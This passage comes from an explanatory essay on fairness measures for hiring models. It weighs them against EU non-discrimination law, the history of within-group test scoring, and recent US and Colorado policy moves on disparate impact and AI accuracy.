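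Equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity are bias preserving. Model A satisfies all three when measured against the hiring column. Demographic parity is bias transforming, since model A fails it. Counterfactual fairness is also bias transforming, because a model that perfectly copied sexist decisions would change its decision if an applicant's sex changed.

Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law is meant both to stop new acts of discrimination and to achieve substantive equality, which means changing practices until groups have a level playing field. A model that preserves past inequality works against substantive equality. They claim that decisions based on bias-preserving measures can amount to prima facie indirect discrimination, which the organisation then has to justify. They do not conclude that these measures are illegal, but they recommend bias-transforming measures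 instead.

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), an earlier article by the same researchers, proposed that judges use a measure called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the rejections with its share of the acceptances, among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. In the hiring record, women are 37.5 percent of those hired and 58 percent of those rejected. Among qualified applicants, women are 37.5 percent of those hired and 100 percent of those rejected.

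The result depends on which differences between applicants count as legitimate grounds for treating them differently. Suppose the 20 rejected women are the only qualified applicants with a gap in employment. If the auditor compares people who match on both qualifications and gaps, everyone in each category gets the same decision, so the disparity disappears. A judge would have to decide whether a gap is a good reason for rejection, since that can't be determined statistically.

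One objection to the 2021 division is that a measure preserves bias only if its label is biased. Model B satisfies equalized odds perfectly when scored against the qualification column, and it repeats none of the employer's mistakes. Equalized odds measured against an accurate diagnosis preserves differences in illness, which a clinic should preserve. The division is therefore useful as a warning about hiring records, but it is a poor guide when the label is a fact that has been measured accurately.

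A legal objection is that a law's general aim is not the same as an employer's duty. EU directives allow positive action, meaning measures that favour a disadvantaged group, but do not generally require employers to take it. The EU's Court of Justice has also limited it:

- In Kalanke (1995), the Court rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men in grades where women were under-represented.
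- In Marschall (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the rule let an individual man's circumstances tip the balance.
- In Abrahamsson (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could prefer a sufficiently qualified woman to a better-qualified man.

If places were limited, Saravanakumar's gate would be hard to defend under these rulings, because it accepts women at random and could admit an unqualified woman ahead of a qualified man. Selecting the 20 qualified women on their merits would avoid this problem.

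Weerts, Xenidis and Tarissan (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, give a reason to doubt that sorting fairness measures into classes can settle whether a system complies with the law. They compared the moral assumptions behind fairness measures with the reasoning of the Court of Justice and found that such assumptions often go unstated in both. They argue, in the words of their subtitle, that the law "is not a decision tree". This is closer to the 2020 article's account of EU law as contextual than to a general recommendation for one class of measures. The 2021 argument still holds in the narrower sense that an organisation relying on equal error rates has to defend its labels.

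### What within-group scoring did to one score

The clearest real example of correcting scores by group is the within-group scoring of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which gave the same score of 70 to a Black applicant with 283 points and a white applicant with 327.

The National Research Council's 1989 report has enough data to work out what this did. For that family of jobs, the Black and white averages were one standard deviation apart, which corresponds to the 44 points between the two raw scores. The average correlation between test scores and job performance in the report was 0.3. The table is based on the assumptions that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups and that a given score predicts the same performance in both.

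| | Black applicant, 283 | White applicant, 283 | White applicant, 327 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile reported | 70 | 32 | 70 |
| Percentile among white workers | 32 | 32 | 70 |
| Chance of outperforming the average white worker | 44% | 44% | 57% |

The adjustment raised the Black applicant's score by 38 percentile points, to match that of a white applicant who was more likely to perform well. Opponents could fairly call that unequal treatment. But the test was a weak predictor, so the 38-point gap in raw scores corresponded to a difference of only 13 percentage points in the chance of performing well.

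Ranking by raw score would have excluded many capable people for a small gain in predicting performance. In the committee's main scenario, it would have referred 20 percent of majority applicants to employers but only 4 percent of minority applicants. Within-group scoring raised the minority figure to 20 percent, while the correlation between scores and performance fell only from 0.22 to 0.20.

The committee also considered an adjustment that depends on how well the test works. If m is the gap between the groups' average scores and r is the correlation with performance, it adds

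(1 − r²) × m

to each minority score. With r at 0.3 this is 91 percent of the gap, or 40 of the 44 points, so the Black applicant's 283 would count as 323 and earn a percentile of about 67. If r were 0.9, the adjustment would be only about 8 points. Within-group scoring aims at equal referral rates whatever the groups' performance, as demographic parity does. The performance-based version aims at equal chances for equally good workers, so it relies on a label, the supervisors' ratings. At the test's actual accuracy the two gave nearly the same results, but the committee thought the performance-based version might be easier to defend in court.

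William Bradford Reynolds, formerly the Justice Department's head of civil rights, regarded within-group scoring as intentional racial discrimination. Keeping it secret from applicants made it harder to defend. Reason's *Testscam* (1991), a hostile account, describes a Virginia applicant named Holman who took the test in December 1989. He was given a handout saying that a score of 50 meant he had beaten 49 percent of test takers nationwide, but the comparison was with his own group. The committee, which supported adjustment, also called it deceptive to withhold this from applicants.

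As a compromise, the committee suggested referring everyone who qualified on either the raw or the adjusted score. In its example, an employer with two openings asks for four applicants. Three white applicants and one Black applicant would qualify on raw scores, while one white applicant and three Black applicants would qualify on adjusted scores. The combined rule refers all six people, so nobody loses a referral, but each faces more competition.

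In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress made it unlawful to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In the same Act, Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute. An employer can therefore be liable for a test that excludes one group too often, but it cannot fix the problem by changing that group's scores and must change the test or stop using it.

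If a hiring model's score counts as the result of an employment-related test, which is a natural reading, the ban covers Darlington's k, Saravanakumar's gate and separate thresholds for men and women. Its effect on training labels is less clear, because the finished model could apply one rule to everybody. But relabelling women because they are women uses sex as a reason, and a court might consider that disparate treatment. The safest correction is to review rejected applications from both sexes by one standard and relabel the people who meet it. This uses evidence about qualifications to look for the true label.

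### The US retreat from disparate impact

Since 2025 the federal government has been trying to remove disparate-impact liability, the part of the law that discourages reliance on biased records. That April, President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which Ballotpedia reproduces. It opens with the principle that equal treatment guarantees "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order directs all agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to review pending cases that rely on this liability.

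An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so rejected applicants can still sue. Civil rights groups object that agencies now work against the law they are supposed to enforce. *Trump's Executive Order*, from the Leadership Conference, points out that the order pushes agencies to ask courts to lift settlements and injunctions the agencies had already won.

Knappenberger reports that the government went further in June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, declared the employment guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. In its view, employers should be liable only for practices that reflect a "significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". They would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose, and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise.

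Other agencies followed. The Education Department withdrew its disparate-impact rule in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, abandoned disparate-impact cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). By October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

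The test under this policy is whether somebody meant to discriminate. That test requires no label, so the policy does not assume that hiring records are correct. But it helps an employer that relies on its records. Under Griggs, the employer would have to show that model A relates to the work. Under the Justice Department's reading, it might only have to explain that copying its past managers saves time. That reading does not bind courts, and a private plaintiff can still ask them to reject it.

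### Colorado and "truthful outputs"

A second executive order did take a position on what a correct output is. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Federal Register in December 2025, criticizes state AI laws and singles out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". It claims the ban "may even force AI models to produce false results" so that companies can avoid unequal treatment or impact. The order set up a task force to sue states and told the Commerce Department to identify laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs".

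The claim assumes that a model's unadjusted output is true, but that depends on what the model predicts. Model B's outputs are all correct as predictions of who is qualified, though some are wrong about whom the employer would have hired. The order therefore relies on the accurate-record assumption without defending it. The worry is more justified when the labels are accurate, as with loan repayment, and a law demands equal approval rates.

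Colorado's 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful differential treatment or impact in important decisions such as hiring and lending, but it did not demand equal rates. It exempted uses of AI meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join the case the same month. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee both by making companies prevent unintended disparities and by exempting efforts to promote diversity.

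The law never took effect. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which starts on January 1, 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the replacement covers only automated technology used for "consequential decisions" and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to CFO Dive, it removes every reference to "algorithmic discrimination." But Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that AI companies can still be liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their products. Colorado has therefore left the standard of fairness to the two parts of ordinary discrimination law.

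In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which a company that secretly steers a model away from accuracy may be deceiving consumers. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* quotes the example of training a model to correct what its developer believes are "historical injustices" in the facts. Complying with a state law would not excuse the company, but a clear and prominent disclosure could.

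The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, replied that the FTC was wrong to treat any attempt to remove bias as a loss of accuracy. The tests on better labels support this reply, at least where the original labels were biased. So does the FTC's own premise, summarised by Steptoe, that consumers expect a system to pursue their intended objective. An employer that wants capable staff doesn't get what it intended from a model trained on prejudiced hiring decisions. Read this way, the proposal favours the true label over the recorded one. It conflicts with Saravanakumar's view only where a fair label departs from an accurate fact, and even then a developer could disclose the departure.

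### Data duties in the EU

The EU has taken the opposite course by regulating bias in training data. Article 10 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Providers must examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and must take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Under strict safeguards, providers may use sensitive data such as ethnicity when they cannot otherwise find and correct bias. Ceccon and colleagues designed their measurements of data bias with these duties in mind.

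The Act originally scheduled these duties for August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 10 does not choose a fairness measure or define an error. An employer's file may accurately record that the employer rejected 20 qualified women, but those 20 labels are wrong for a system meant to find qualified applicants. Because the Act ties data quality to the system's purpose, it leans towards the true label here. The separate duty to look for discriminatory bias applies even when the labels are correct. In the case where girls' schools taught less mathematics, the provider would still have to examine whether using the labels could lead to unlawful discrimination.
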